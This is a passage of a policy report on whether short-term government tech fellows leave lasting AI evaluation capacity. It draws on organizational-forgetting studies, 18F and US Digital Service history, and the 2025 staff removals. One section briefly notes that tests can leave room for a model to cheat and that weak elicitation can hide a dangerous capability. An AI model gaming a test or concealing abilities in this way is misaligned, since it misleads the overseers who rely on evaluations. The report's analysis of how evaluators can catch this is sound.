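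Applying this result to AI experts takes some guesswork. The four programs were not aimed at technologists, and the study counted state and local jobs as well as federal ones. The comparison could also be biased if some finalists missed a fellowship because they had accepted another job while waiting, as may have happened with the Presidential Management Fellows. The gap may have narrowed because fellows left government or because finalists joined it, and these would mean very different things for an agency trying to keep its staff. Still, this is stronger evidence than any program's own count, and it shows that a fellowship can affect where people work for years afterward.

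### What a cohort of 500 would leave behind

The published rates can replace the invented 95% and 10% in the cohort formula. The table assumes 500 recruits on two-year terms and 10% yearly attrition after those terms end.

| Conversion rate borrowed from | Share who stay | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Corps, first class | 92% | 460 | 335 | 198 |
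| TechCongress | 27% | 135 | 98 | 58 |
| US Digital Service | 11% | 55 | 40 | 24 |

The true range is probably narrower than the table suggests, because the 92% is based on stated plans, the 27% counts only jobs in Congress, and the 11% counts only alumni the unit knew about. It is still wide, and the Tech Force resembles the programs at both ends. Many of its recruits are early in their careers, like Digital Corps fellows, but most enter at GS-14, where they will compete with experienced staff for permanent posts.

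The numbers for AI oversight would be much smaller. If 25 of the 500 recruits tested AI systems or checked developers' safety claims, 17 of them would still be in government after five years at the Digital Corps rate, and 2 at the Digital Service rate. Seventeen people could run a testing program, but two would be too few.

Even those who stay in government may move to another agency or work on subjects other than AI. The 87% of Digital Corps graduates who remained in government took jobs "across government", so an agency that trained one may have lost that person to another. Of the five TechCongress fellows who became staffers in 2025, four cover AI or emerging technology, all alongside other subjects. One of them also covers labor, trade, manufacturing, consumer protection and telecommunications. Counting the people who can evaluate an AI model would require knowing what each former fellow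 does now, and none of these programs publishes that for all its alumni.

No one can yet calculate what share of Tech Force fellows stay, because the earliest two-year terms don't end until May 2028. A fellow who accepts an extension could still be working in 2029 without having moved into a career appointment. OPM's figures will be comparable with those of earlier programs only if they list extensions separately from career appointments and count everyone who started, including those who left early.

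## What knowledge is lost when experts leave

When an expert leaves, an agency keeps only the part of their knowledge that other people, documents or software also hold. Researchers have mostly studied this loss in factories, where output is easy to count. Some found that organizations lose most of what they know within months, while others found almost no loss. The amount lost seems to depend a lot on where an organization keeps its knowledge. The number of people who leave matters less than one might expect.

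### The forgetting model

Economists often use an organization's past output as a measure of what it has learned. In the simplest version, knowledge is total output to date, so it can never shrink. To allow for forgetting, they assume that only part of the stock survives from one month to the next:

K_t = λK_{t−1} + q_t

Here K_t is the organization's knowledge at the end of month t, q_t is what it learned during that month, and λ (lambda) is the share of the previous month's knowledge that it retained. If λ is 1, the organization forgets nothing.

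An organization that learns nothing new for a year keeps λ^12 of its knowledge, which is about 3% when λ = 0.75 and about 54% when λ = 0.95. If it learns at a steady monthly rate q, its knowledge levels off at q/(1 − λ), where each month's losses cancel that month's gains. An organization with λ = 0.75 therefore never accumulates more than 4 months' worth of learning, however many years it works, while one with λ = 0.95 can accumulate up to 20 months' worth.

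Performance falls more slowly than knowledge. The economists Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson studied a car plant where ten times the production experience meant about half as many defects per car. At that rate, a plant left with 54% of its knowledge would make about 20% more defects, and one left with 3% would make nearly three times as many.

In the model, every cause of forgetting lowers λ, including departures, lost records and lack of practice, so a low value doesn't show that turnover caused the forgetting. To show that, a researcher has to check whether organizations that lose more people also forget more.

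### Ships and aircraft

Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated λ in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990). They used monthly records from American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standardized cargo vessel, during the Second World War. Many yards built almost the same ship but started at different times, which made them easy to compare. The researchers related each yard's output to its labor, equipment and stock of knowledge, and found that a λ of about 0.75 a month best fitted the records. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an essay on the work of the physicist César Hidalgo, reports their estimates as a loss of 15% to 25% a month.

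They then accounted for each yard's hiring and departures, and found no significant effect on productivity. If the yards were losing knowledge, turnover didn't seem to be the reason. Yards that opened later started out more productive than the early yards had, which suggests that some knowledge could transfer to a completely new workforce.

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, rebuilt the data from original documents in the National Archives and found that the yards forgot much more slowly than earlier estimates suggested, and possibly not at all. The richer records let him account for changes in what each yard was building. Without that correction, a yard that switches to a more complicated ship can look as if it has forgotten how to build the old one. Hidalgo, as quoted in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, puts the corrected loss at 3% to 6% a month.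 At those rates, a yard that stopped building would still have 48% to 69% of its knowledge after a year, compared with 3% under the older estimate.

In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), C. Lanier Benkard estimated that Lockheed, while producing the L-1011 airliner, lost about 39% of its experience each year, or 4% a month. He also found that experience with one version of the plane carried over only partly to the next.

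*Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a challenge to that result by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analyzed costs at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s and knew of other reasons a plane might become more expensive to build. Suppliers ran short of parts, workers went on strike, and airlines sometimes had parts pulled from unfinished planes to fix grounded ones. Once the three economists included these events, they could explain the costs of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 without any organizational forgetting. For the L-1011, they had to estimate parts shortages indirectly, but forgetting again seemed much less important than Benkard had found.

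They also looked at costs around strikes, when most of a plant's experienced workers stop work at once. Costs rose slightly just before and after each strike, then quickly returned to normal. Supervisors and managers had taken over on the production line during the strikes, so some people who knew the work were still doing it. This suggests that a small permanent core can preserve a lot of knowledge if its members do the technical work themselves. Strikes are an imperfect comparison, though, because most former fellows don't come back as strikers do.

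### How new workers inherited a car plant's learning

*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) studies what happened when new people took over work that others had spent weeks learning. It uses an automaker's records of nearly 200,000 cars, covering several hundred operations on each. The plant had just redesigned its cars and reorganized its assembly line, so everyone was starting more or less afresh. Defects fell from about 70 per car to about 20 in eight weeks, then more slowly to about 10 over the rest of the year.

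Seven weeks after production began, the plant added a second shift of new workers, whose training was a week of watching the first shift. They made fewer defects than the first shift from the start, and over the year their rate was 5% to 10% lower on average. Absences also had little effect on defects. Levitt and colleagues concluded that most of the learning was in the plant's equipment and organization, with comparatively little in individual workers.

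Their estimates of forgetting deserve less weight than the second shift's results, because allowing for forgetting barely improved the model's fit to the data. The estimates suggest that the plant lost 3% to 7% of its experience every week, or roughly 14% to 28% a month, about as fast as the original shipyard estimate.

Replacing a cohort of government fellows is harder than adding a second shift at the plant, where the first shift was still working when the second one started and the same managers ran the line. If the fellows leave before their successors arrive, the successors have nobody to watch for a week. The handover at the plant also affected the first shift, whose defects were about 15% higher than expected while the second shift was getting started, possibly because people who had been fixing the first shift's problems were busy with the newcomers.

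### When turnover does harm

Turnover can do more damage in services than it seems to have done in the shipyards. Zeynep Ton and Robert Huckman, in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (2008), studied 48 months of data from a large American retail chain. On average, higher turnover went with lower profit margins and worse customer service. It did a lot of harm in stores where managers let staff depart from standard procedures, but no measurable harm where managers enforced them. Ton and Huckman limited their conclusion to work that consists of repeating known tasks.

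Even with fixed procedures, an organization may be able to absorb only so much turnover. Jan Wynen and colleagues, in *Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019), compared 30 divisions of a single agency over time. For tasks with many prescribed rules, performance rose with turnover up to a point and then fell. Other organizations may get no net benefit from turnover. Zubanov, in *Performance Costs and Benefits of Collective Turnover*, examined two retail firms and found that turnover hurt performance more than it helped in both. He counted more than 150 published studies on the subject, with conflicting results, so no single study is a sound basis for setting a government team's target rate.

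Checking a developer's safety claims takes more judgment than running a shop. Kathleen Carley's *Organizational Learning and Personnel Turnover* (1992) simulates something closer to that work, with organizations that face a series of similar but never identical problems, each too complex for one person to understand fully. Teams generally learned faster and better than hierarchies, but high turnover hurt hierarchies less. Small groups of AI evaluators probably work more like teams, so they would learn quickly but be vulnerable when people leave. A simulation can't show how much turnover would hurt a real office.

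### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Procedures can preserve only the knowledge that someone can put into words. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied the knowledge that people can't put into words in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). According to Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, they distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can store and copy in documents or computer files, from tacit knowledge, which has to pass largely from person to person.

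Even the first bomb designers underestimated how much of this knowledge they would need. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing an atomic bomb would be too easy. The physicists thought the difficult part was producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had not taken seriously enough.

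MacKenzie and Spinardi saw the same difficulty in later weapons programs, which often had to rediscover what earlier designers knew, even when they had detailed information about a working bomb. This evidence is weaker than the factory studies because the weapons programs also had to build an industry and obtain scarce materials, so nobody can say how much of their delay came from missing know-how.

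Their worry about the United States is closer to the problem of short-term experts leaving. The country had stopped full nuclear tests three years before they published. Designers who had taken a weapon all the way to a test would retire, leaving people without that experience to judge whether changes in an aging weapon mattered. These successors would still have the documents but might not know which details were important.

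Equipment can be useless for the same reason. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* describes how Moses Brown, an early New England textile manufacturer, bought a copy of an English spinning machine. Its builders had seen the original but didn't know how to operate it, and the copy had faults. Brown could not start proper production until Samuel Slater, who had run such machines in England, arrived and repaired it.

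### How governments forget

Governments rarely have a measure like defects per car, so research on their memory relies more on cases and interviews. Christopher Pollitt, a scholar of public administration, asked in *Bureaucracies Remember, Post-Bureaucratic Organizations Forget?* (2009) whether modern reforms had made governments more forgetful. Traditional departments had long-serving staff, stable structures and orderly files. Reformers wanted more flexible organizations, but the frequent reorganizations and short contracts that followed made it harder to remember why earlier officials had done things a certain way. Alastair Stark's *Explaining Institutional Amnesia in Government* (2019) examines the problem in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

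A team staffed through tours of duty has several of the features that worried Pollitt. But neither his work nor Stark's gives a rate of loss comparable to λ, so their research can explain how a department loses knowledge but not how much worse it then performs.

In *Moving On* (2019), Tom Sasse and Emma Norris of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, estimated some of the costs of civil service turnover at between £36 million and £74 million a year, counting recruitment, training and lost productivity. They looked at officials who moved to other government jobs as well as those who left government, since the old team has to replace the person's knowledge either way.

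This is a small sum for a civil service whose pay bill runs to billions of pounds, and on its own it would give ministers little reason to worry about turnover. Bad decisions, such as repeating a failed policy because nobody remembers the first attempt, would cost more, but that cost is much harder to estimate.

### What an AI evaluator knows

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much knowledge an AI testing team loses when its staff leave, so applying the research on ships, shops and weapons to AI evaluation is an inference.

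A team can store much of an evaluator's work, including the test questions, scoring code, logs of earlier runs and a written protocol. With these, a new employee could run an established test on a new model and compare the result with older ones. This resembles the second shift at the car plant, and strict procedures should protect such work from turnover much as they protected the well-run stores.

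Elicitation, the skill of finding out what a model can really do, is harder to hand over. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the evaluator gave it unclear instructions, poor tools or too little time. An evaluator who stops too early will report that a dangerous ability is absent when it is there. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, and the same model scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified the higher score, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

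A successor could reuse the adapted setup if someone had saved it. But the next model might need a different one, and the successor would first have to suspect that 70% was too low. Someone writing a protocol can list the things to try but can't easily explain how to tell when a score looks wrong.

Evaluators need similar judgment to spot a flawed test. A test may leave room for cheating, have mistakes in its answer key, or use questions the model saw during training. A checklist can cover faults a team has seen before. Finding a new one usually means reading through what the model did and noticing something odd, which is easier for a person who has read many ordinary runs.

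Evaluators also get to know people at the companies. When a result makes no sense, it helps to know which engineer can explain how the company set up the model, and whether that engineer will answer candidly. A departing evaluator can leave a list of contacts, but the successor still has to earn their trust. These relationships probably matter more where the government relies on voluntary agreements, because officials with no legal right to an answer depend on goodwill.

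If this reasoning is right, turnover will do little harm to routine testing and much more to unusual cases, such as the first test of a new kind of hazard or a dispute over a company's evidence. The office could also lose its best people without anyone noticing the damage, because the scores it publishes could look as reliable as before. A car plant learns of its mistakes by counting defects and from customers who return faulty cars, but an evaluation team that misses a dangerous ability in an AI model gets no such warning until someone else discovers the ability.

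An evaluation team could measure some of this directly by giving new staff the written protocol for an earlier test, having them run it on the same model without help from the original team, and comparing the scores. A large gap would show that much of the method had never been written down. Testing bodies do not appear to have published such comparisons.

### When old knowledge stops being useful

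Some knowledge in AI evaluation goes out of date very quickly, so retaining it matters less. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the best AI models scored under 1%. Eight months later, a model had reached 100% on an adapted setup. An evaluator who left in March with a good sense of what models couldn't do would have been badly wrong by November. A recruit who had spent those months working with the newest models might have been more useful, even with no experience of government.

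*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), by the organizational theorist James March, makes a theoretical case for fresh recruits too. In its simple simulation, members gradually adopt the organization's shared beliefs, and the organization updates those beliefs by learning from the members who are most often right. Over time everyone comes to hold the same beliefs, including the mistaken ones. If the world then changes, the organization may have nobody left who holds the belief that is now correct. Newcomers know less on average than the people they replace, but some of what they know is new to the organization.

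*Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning* (2024) works out how much turnover is best in a simplified version of the simulation. Its formula depends on v, the chance that the correct answer is drawn afresh in each round. With both learning rates set at one half, the best share of members to replace in each round is

u* = [v² + 3v − √(2v(v + 3)(3v + 1))] / (v² − 3v − 2).

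The best turnover is about 11% per round when the chance of a fresh draw is 1% per round, and about 26% when that chance is 10%. An organization therefore needs more newcomers when the world changes faster, but even with the best turnover, its average knowledge tends to fall as change speeds up.

These percentages can't serve as hiring targets because a round of the simulation doesn't correspond to a month or a year. The model also leaves out much of what experienced evaluators contribute, such as designing tests and persuading companies to hand over their records. Its members only have beliefs that are right or wrong. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which added more realistic features to March's simulation, found that low levels of turnover were beneficial.

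The car plant provides some evidence on how experience ages. Seventeen weeks after it started making the first version of its car, the plant added a second. Both shifts were well practiced by then, but defects on the new version started out far above the current rate on the old one. They were still lower than the first version's had been at its own launch, and they fell to the first version's current level within four weeks. So only some of the plant's experience was useful for the new version.

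A third version averaged about 16 defects per car over the last 12 weeks of the year, twice as many as the other two. Its launch also raised defects on the first version by almost 30%, perhaps because the new car's problems took attention away from the old one. AI evaluators may face a similar problem with every major model release, and in late 2026 the leading companies were releasing new models every few weeks.

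Evaluators' knowledge of particular models, such as which prompts work, which tools help and what score is normal, probably goes out of date fastest. Recruits fresh from AI companies or research groups may know more about these things than long-serving staff. Knowledge of statistics, experimental design and how companies present their evidence goes out of date more slowly, and a record of what companies said about earlier models becomes more useful as it grows. New recruits can therefore replace only part of what an experienced evaluator knows.

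March's argument also supports gradual turnover, which is different from replacing a whole team at once. In the simplified model, even 26% turnover leaves about three-quarters of the members in place each round, and newcomers can learn from the beliefs those members share. People hired in a talent surge tend to arrive and leave together. Nearly all of the Tech Force engineers working in November 2026 had started within the previous six months. Unless agencies extend their appointments or hire them permanently, those who complete their two years will leave over an equally short period in 2028.

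## What earlier digital-service programs left behind

By 2024, 18F and the US Digital Service had been sending technologists into federal agencies on short terms for ten years. Most of the early recruits had left, and some of their projects had outlasted them. Auditors examined the programs several times in that decade. They checked whether clients were satisfied, whether the programs measured their own results and whether 18F covered its costs, but not whether agencies could do the work themselves once the experts had gone. Studies that follow individual teams, tools and laws over several years provide better evidence of that.

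### Satisfied clients, unmeasured results

In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed the agency managers of 32 projects on which 18F had worked and 13 on which the Digital Service had worked. GAO's *Digital Service Programs* gives the results:

| Program | Very satisfied | Moderately satisfied | Neither | Moderately dissatisfied | No response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18F | 16 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
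| US Digital Service | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The 18F row adds up to 31, but there were 32 projects. *Digital Service Programs* (Powner, 2016), GAO's testimony to Congress on the draft findings, put the response rate for 18F at 84%, which fits 27 replies out of 32. One of those 27 managers gave no rating, so the last column should probably be six. Of the managers who gave a rating, 88% were satisfied with 18F, and all nine who rated the Digital Service were satisfied with it. Even if every manager without a rating was dissatisfied, the shares would still be 72% for 18F and 69% for the Digital Service.

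18F's *GAO report shows satisfied customers, areas for improvement* (2016) called the survey "solid data that we are on the right track", though six managers complained of poor customer service and four of unexpectedly high costs. But even a very satisfied manager may have a new website that nobody in the office knows how to change. The survey touched on this problem only indirectly, in the written comments. At least two managers credited 18F with valuable teaching, and one said its experts had helped the agency's team understand agile development, in which programmers release software in small pieces and revise it as they go. Teaching was a small part of 18F's work. Of the 32 projects, 19 were custom software and only four included training.

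Neither program had fully measured its own results. 18F had five goals and 17 performance measures, but it had not assessed itself against them, and seven of the measures were only promises to create a measure later. The Digital Service had four goals but a target for only one. It aimed to place 200 experts in agencies by December 2017, and had placed 152 by May 2016. It had no measure for its goal to "cultivate better buyers within government", which was much closer to lasting capacity.

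How the U.S. Digital Service chose projects may help explain the gap. Its *USDS 2016 Impact Report* (2016) lists three criteria in order of importance: how many people in great need a project would help, how effective and cost-efficient it would be, and whether other agencies could reuse the technology. A project could do well on all three and still leave the agency as dependent on outside help as before.

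GSA, which housed 18F, carried out GAO's recommendations, and by November 2020 18F was reporting results every quarter. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that housed the Digital Service, did not set measures for the program as a whole. The Digital Service said in 2021 that it preferred to report on the success of individual projects. OMB told GAO in December 2022, and again in May 2024, that it planned no further action.

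### 18F's finances

18F charged agencies by the hour and drew its operating money from a GSA fund that customers' payments were meant to replenish. GSA's inspector general investigated after several senior GSA officials raised concerns. The resulting report, *Evaluation of 18F* (2016), found that 18F had lost $31.66 million between its launch in 2014 and June 2016. Managers had forecast revenue of $84.2 million for fiscal year 2016, but 18F had earned only $27.8 million after three quarters. Its staff had grown from 33 to 201 in two years. GSA's leaders replied that many programs paid from the same fund lose money at first, and that they intended to recover the cost later.

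When it announced its findings, GSA OIG (2016) stressed that 18F staff spent more than half their time on work that no client paid for. That sounds worse than it was, because the unbilled 52% included leave and training. Under its own financial model, 18F needed to bill only 50% to 53% of staff time, and it billed 48%. A gap of two to five percentage points can't explain most of the loss. Hiring ahead of revenue probably mattered more.

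Some other problems were harder to defend. Half of 18F's 202 client agreements were signed after their start dates, and staff logged billable hours on 50 projects before the agreements were final. GSA's lawyers had warned 18F against this at least 22 times. According to GSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2017), a separate inspection found that 18F "routinely disregarded and circumvented" basic information security rules. GSA's own 2017 inquiry concluded that the fund could properly pay for such work, but that the leaders of 18F's parent service had committed gross mismanagement.

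18F later came much closer to breaking even. GAO's *Information Technology* (2021) gives these figures, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Revenue | Costs | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 32.5 | 33.1 | −0.6 |
| 2020 | 30.2 | 33.5 | −3.2 |
| 2021 (projected) | 35.6 | 34.7 | +0.9 |
| 2022 (projected) | 36.2 | 37.4 | −1.2 |

Cost recovery is a reasonable test of whether agencies want a service enough to pay for it, but it can be a misleading test of capacity, because an agency keeps buying hours until it learns to do the work itself. 18F's director, Aaron Snow, seems to have recognized this problem. He said in June 2016 that he eventually wanted 18F teaching agencies and helping them buy technology, "but not actually engaging in build". By 2021 the first of 18F's six goals was to develop digital skills inside its client agencies. GAO listed that goal but didn't assess progress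 toward it, because Congress had asked about duplication. It found no duplicated work among the two programs' 504 projects, though the programs had published overlapping guidance.

18F also moved away from the two-year tour of duty. In 2016, 93% of its posts were time-limited, mostly for two years, renewable once. In 2019 it began hiring more people for four years, renewable to eight, because constantly replacing staff took too many resources while demand for its services continued. By March 2021 it had hired 40% of its staff on the longer terms. The Digital Service kept the shorter terms. Its administrator had told GAO in 2016 that avoiding permanent appointments let it keep bringing in new people and ideas.

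None of these audits tested for capacity directly. An auditor could have done so by returning a year after the experts left, finding out who had made the latest changes to the software, and counting the agency employees who could make the next ones.

### The agency teams

President Obama's budget for fiscal year 2016 proposed money for digital-service teams inside 25 agencies, so that each would have its own technologists. The Digital Service would help recruit them. Six agencies had signed charters for their teams by April 2016. In its final report that year, GAO said nine agencies did not plan to set up a team by September, most of them because they had not received the money.

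At least eight of the 25 agencies got a team. By February 2021, the Digital Service had teams at only three: Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs. The Defense Department's team had become independent of it in August 2019. The Digital Service had closed the other four, at Education, Justice, State and the Treasury, in 2016 and 2017, as they finished projects and it reassigned their staff. Including the Defense Department's, four of the 25 planned teams survived for five years.

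Those closures show a weakness in lending staff to agencies. The Digital Service could reassign them when a project ended, even though the agency still had to run the system. GAO does not say whether anyone at the four departments had learned enough to take over. By contrast, the three departments that kept their teams had been reimbursing the Digital Service for part of the staff's pay and benefits since fiscal year 2019. Paying may have given them a reason to keep the teams, or they may have paid because the teams were already useful. Either way, the surviving teams had funding beyond the Digital Service's own budget, which was only $8 million in 2021 before a one-time addition of $200 million for pandemic recovery.

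Veterans Affairs went furthest toward making its digital-service team part of the department. In January 2016 it had more digital-service staff than any other agency. The U.S. Digital Service's *2016 Report to Congress* (2016) lists veterans' disability claims and Vets.gov, a website meant to combine the department's online services, among its main projects. The department merged Vets.gov into its main site, VA.gov, in 2018. In early 2020 the team moved into the office of the chief technology officer, who works under the chief information officer (CIO), the official legally responsible for the department's technology.

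Here a tool stayed in use, and the team gained a place in the department's hierarchy and a share of its budget. It is less clear how many of the original experts stayed or how much their career colleagues learned. But after the move, when a technologist left, the team still had work to do, which gave the department a reason to hire a replacement. Departments where the Digital Service had closed its teams no longer had a post to fill.

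### Letting experts screen applicants

One of the Digital Service's most durable contributions was to hiring. Agencies usually ask applicants to rate their own skills in a questionnaire, and personnel specialists then check the answers against résumés. The specialists may know little about the job, so they can't easily tell skilled engineers from those who only rate themselves highly. Matt Cutts, then head of the Digital Service, said in 2019 that nearly half of public postings for technical jobs at GS-12, a middle grade, ended with no one selected (Federal Times, *Can agencies improve hiring by letting current feds in on the process*, 2019).

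U.S. Digital Service's *Changing how the government hires technical talent* describes a different method that the Digital Service and OPM began testing in January 2019. People who already do the job work with personnel specialists to write the requirements, then review the résumés and phone interviews. Only applicants who pass count as qualified, and the hiring agency applies veterans' preference after that. U.S. Digital Service's *SMEQA initial pilots final report* explains that this order matters because agencies using the old method struggled to tell which applicants were qualified, and many managers went to great lengths to avoid competitive hiring.

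More than 220 people applied for an IT position in the National Park Service pilot. Experts judged 11% of them, or about 24, to be qualified, and the Park Service selected 13. Federal News Network's *Agencies find higher quality candidates under new Digital Service, OPM hiring pilot* reported that the health department selected seven in its own pilot. *CX hiring pilot* reported that in a later pilot, for jobs improving the public's experience of government services, agencies had selected half of the 44 qualified applicants and 17 had accepted.

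U.S. Digital Service's *Results* reports 17 hiring rounds across 42 agencies, including the pilots. Of 6,450 applicants, 933 qualified, 406 were selected and 274 accepted. The experts passed about one applicant in seven, and fewer than a third of those who passed accepted a job. These totals show that the method produces hires under the ordinary rules, but not whether those hires did better work than people chosen by questionnaire.

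With this method, the short-term technologists were also partly restoring an older civil-service practice. GovLoop's *USDS, OPM Test New Ideas for Improving Hiring Outcomes* reports that officials told audiences agencies used to involve experts in this way and had mostly stopped when they automated hiring with self-assessment questionnaires.

Congress then wrote the idea into law with the Chance to Compete Act, which President Biden signed on December 23, 2024, according to Social Security Administration's *The President Signs S. 59, the "Chance to Compete Act of 2024"* (2025). The act directs agencies to move from self-assessment to tests of the skills a job requires, such as structured interviews, according to Federal News Network's *More federal hiring reforms to come, as Congress passes Chance to Compete*. It also gives a formal role to the "subject matter expert," which U.S. Congress'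 *118th Congress Public Law 188* defines as an employee or selecting official who understands the job's duties and the skills it needs, and whom the agency's hiring unit picks to help develop and run the tests.

The law has outlasted the administration that signed it, but hiring practices have changed slowly. OPM's *Chance to Compete Act of 2024 Consolidated Report to Congress* (2025) found that 91% of job announcements open to the public in fiscal year 2025 still relied only on applicants' ratings of themselves. Timing partly explains this, since OPM gave agencies until September 30, 2025, the last day of that fiscal year, to stop ranking candidates by self-assessment. OPM has kept training people in the Digital Service's method, including 53 "master trainers" who can teach it within their agencies.

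Cost is a harder problem. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, argues that the traditional way of developing tests, with specialist psychologists, would probably be too expensive across much of the federal workforce. Only 15% of the 117 agencies that report to OPM on its hiring plan had such psychologists working on assessments. Of the four things that can outlast a short-term expert, this case left a procedure and a legal duty, but not enough money or staff to carry out the duty fully.

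The method also relies on existing experts to choose new ones, so an agency that has lost its last AI evaluator would have to borrow an expert from another agency to screen applicants for the job.

### Shared tools and training

In 2015, 18F and the Digital Service started the U.S. Web Design System, a library of code and guidance that lets agencies build consistent, accessible websites without designing every button from scratch. A 2018 law, the 21st Century Integrated Digital Experience Act, requires new and redesigned federal websites to follow standards set by 18F's parent service. The law gives agencies a reason to keep using the library and gives GSA a reason to maintain it.

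Login.gov, which the two programs launched together in 2017, lets people use one account for many government websites. It remained in service, but its managers misled customers about whether it met a government standard for checking that users are who they claim to be. According to GSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2023), GSA knowingly billed 22 agencies more than $10 million for identity checks that did not meet the standard. GSA also made misleading statements to obtain $187 million from a federal technology fund. More than a year later, GAO's *Identity Verification* (2024) still recommended that GSA address the government's technical guidance on identity checks.

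Login.gov outlasted many of its builders and had money and users, yet the institution around it failed at a basic task of oversight. Its customers, federal agencies with their own technology offices, apparently relied on GSA's word that the service met the standard. An agency takes the same risk if it accepts an AI developer's description of its safety tests without checking it.

The Digital Service also tried to pass knowledge directly to career staff. Working with OMB's procurement office, it ran a public competition to design a course for the officials who buy digital services, offering the winner $250,000 to develop and test it. Thirty contracting officials from more than ten agencies completed the pilot in March 2016. OMB then began moving the course to the Federal Acquisition Institute, which trains the government's buyers, so it could become part of a professional certification. Because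 training was the institute's regular job, the course could continue after the experts who started it left.

### Direct File

The government can stop offering a digital tool even if it works. A team from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the Digital Service, 18F and private contractors built Direct File, a free online service for filing federal income tax returns. The IRS tested it in 12 states in 2024, and about 140,000 people used it to file. The next year, the IRS expanded it to 25 states, and almost 300,000 people used it. In November 2025, the agency told states that it would not offer the service for the 2026 filing season.

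Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that few people had used Direct File and that private companies could do the job better. Supporters pointed out that users were highly satisfied and that the service was only two years old. Neither argument depended on whether the IRS was technically able to run it. No law required the agency to offer Direct File, so officials could end it without asking Congress.

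The IRS published most of Direct File's code in 2025, and anyone can still read or reuse it. The code is probably the part of Direct File that is easiest to preserve and least useful on its own, because tax law changes every year and restarting the service would require a budget, agreements with the states, and people who understand both the rules and the software.

### Whether central units build agencies' skills or replace them

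Scholars have mostly studied these programs as organizations and have paid less attention to what the agencies they helped could do afterward. Ines Mergel's *Digital service teams in government* (2019) describes them as technology units that governments set up outside the CIO's office because digital reform was moving too slowly. Amanda Clarke's *Digital government units* (2020) finds that units in several countries share beliefs about how to work, including a preference for agile development, design based on users' needs and quick delivery. The units differ in their funding and formal powers. In the United States, for example, the Digital Service had its own appropriation and generally chose its projects, while 18F mostly worked for agencies that asked for help and could pay.

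Being outside the CIO's office helps such a unit move fast. One client told GAO that the Digital Service had responded within hours, quickly learned the agency's system and pushed for improvements "beyond the scope of USDS's responsibility". The arrangement also causes friction, because federal law makes the CIO responsible for the agency's technology. A 2014 law gave CIOs a significant role in technology budgets and the power to approve contracts, but the Digital Service's policy had the leaders of agency teams report to the agency's head or deputy. Nextgov's *Digital Service Teams Sidestep CIOs, Lack Clear Performance Metrics* (2016) reported that this policy conflicted with the law.

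GAO looked at four departments in 2016, and only Homeland Security had written down how its digital-service team and its CIO would work together. The State Department's CIO reported limited involvement with the team there, although the Defense Department's CIO reported working closely with its team. The relationship between CIO and team was partly a dispute over authority, but it also affected what remained after the team left. The CIO's staff would usually have to run whatever the team built, and they would be poorly placed to take it over if they had been kept out of the work.

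By February 2021, all three remaining agency teams had defined their relationship with their agency's CIO. The health department's charter gave the head of its team "unfettered access" to the CIO and responsibility for advising the CIO on budgets and purchases for the team's projects. Veterans Affairs put its team under the CIO. Both arrangements brought the technologists closer to the permanent staff but probably made the teams slower and less independent.

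One argument is that central units build skill in the agencies that work with them. Career staff can learn new methods from colleagues who have used them, buy technology more intelligently, and depend less on contractors. Training, shared tools and expert screening all support this view. The opposing argument is that a central unit lets an agency postpone hiring its own technologists. It may also recruit people who would otherwise have worked for the agency, and do the most difficult work itself, so the agency's staff get little practice.

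Temporary experts may or may not leave lasting skills behind, depending on who does the next piece of work after they leave. The record up to 2021 suggests that an agency is more likely to keep the skills when it has its own posts for them, as at Veterans Affairs, than when a central unit can reassign the staff. But this evidence comes from a handful of teams, and the departments that kept theirs may have been the ones whose leaders already cared most about technology. No evaluator appears to have compared similar agencies that received similar help, some with permanent posts and some without, as a fair test would require.

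## What the removals of 2025 showed about short-term staff

President Trump began his second term on January 20, 2025. Within six weeks, his administration had dismissed thousands of recent hires, remade the US Digital Service and closed 18F. Many of the technologists it removed were on tours of duty. But most of the technology workers who left the government that year resigned or retired, and many of them had held permanent jobs.

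### January to March 2025

On his first day in office, Trump signed an order renaming the Digital Service the US DOGE Service (Goldman, *Elon Musk overhauled the Obama-era Digital Services agency*, 2025). DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, was a cost-cutting effort led by Elon Musk. The next day, people with White House visitors' badges began questioning the Digital Service's staff about their qualifications and politics. In a letter, 21 of the staff wrote that several interviewers would not identify themselves and showed little technical ability (Slodysko and Tau, *21 tech staffers quit from DOGE en masse*, 2025).

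OPM told agencies to identify their probationary employees and decide which ones to keep. On January 28 it announced the deferred resignation program, which let employees go on paid leave if they agreed to quit or retire by the end of September. Agencies began dismissing probationary employees in February.

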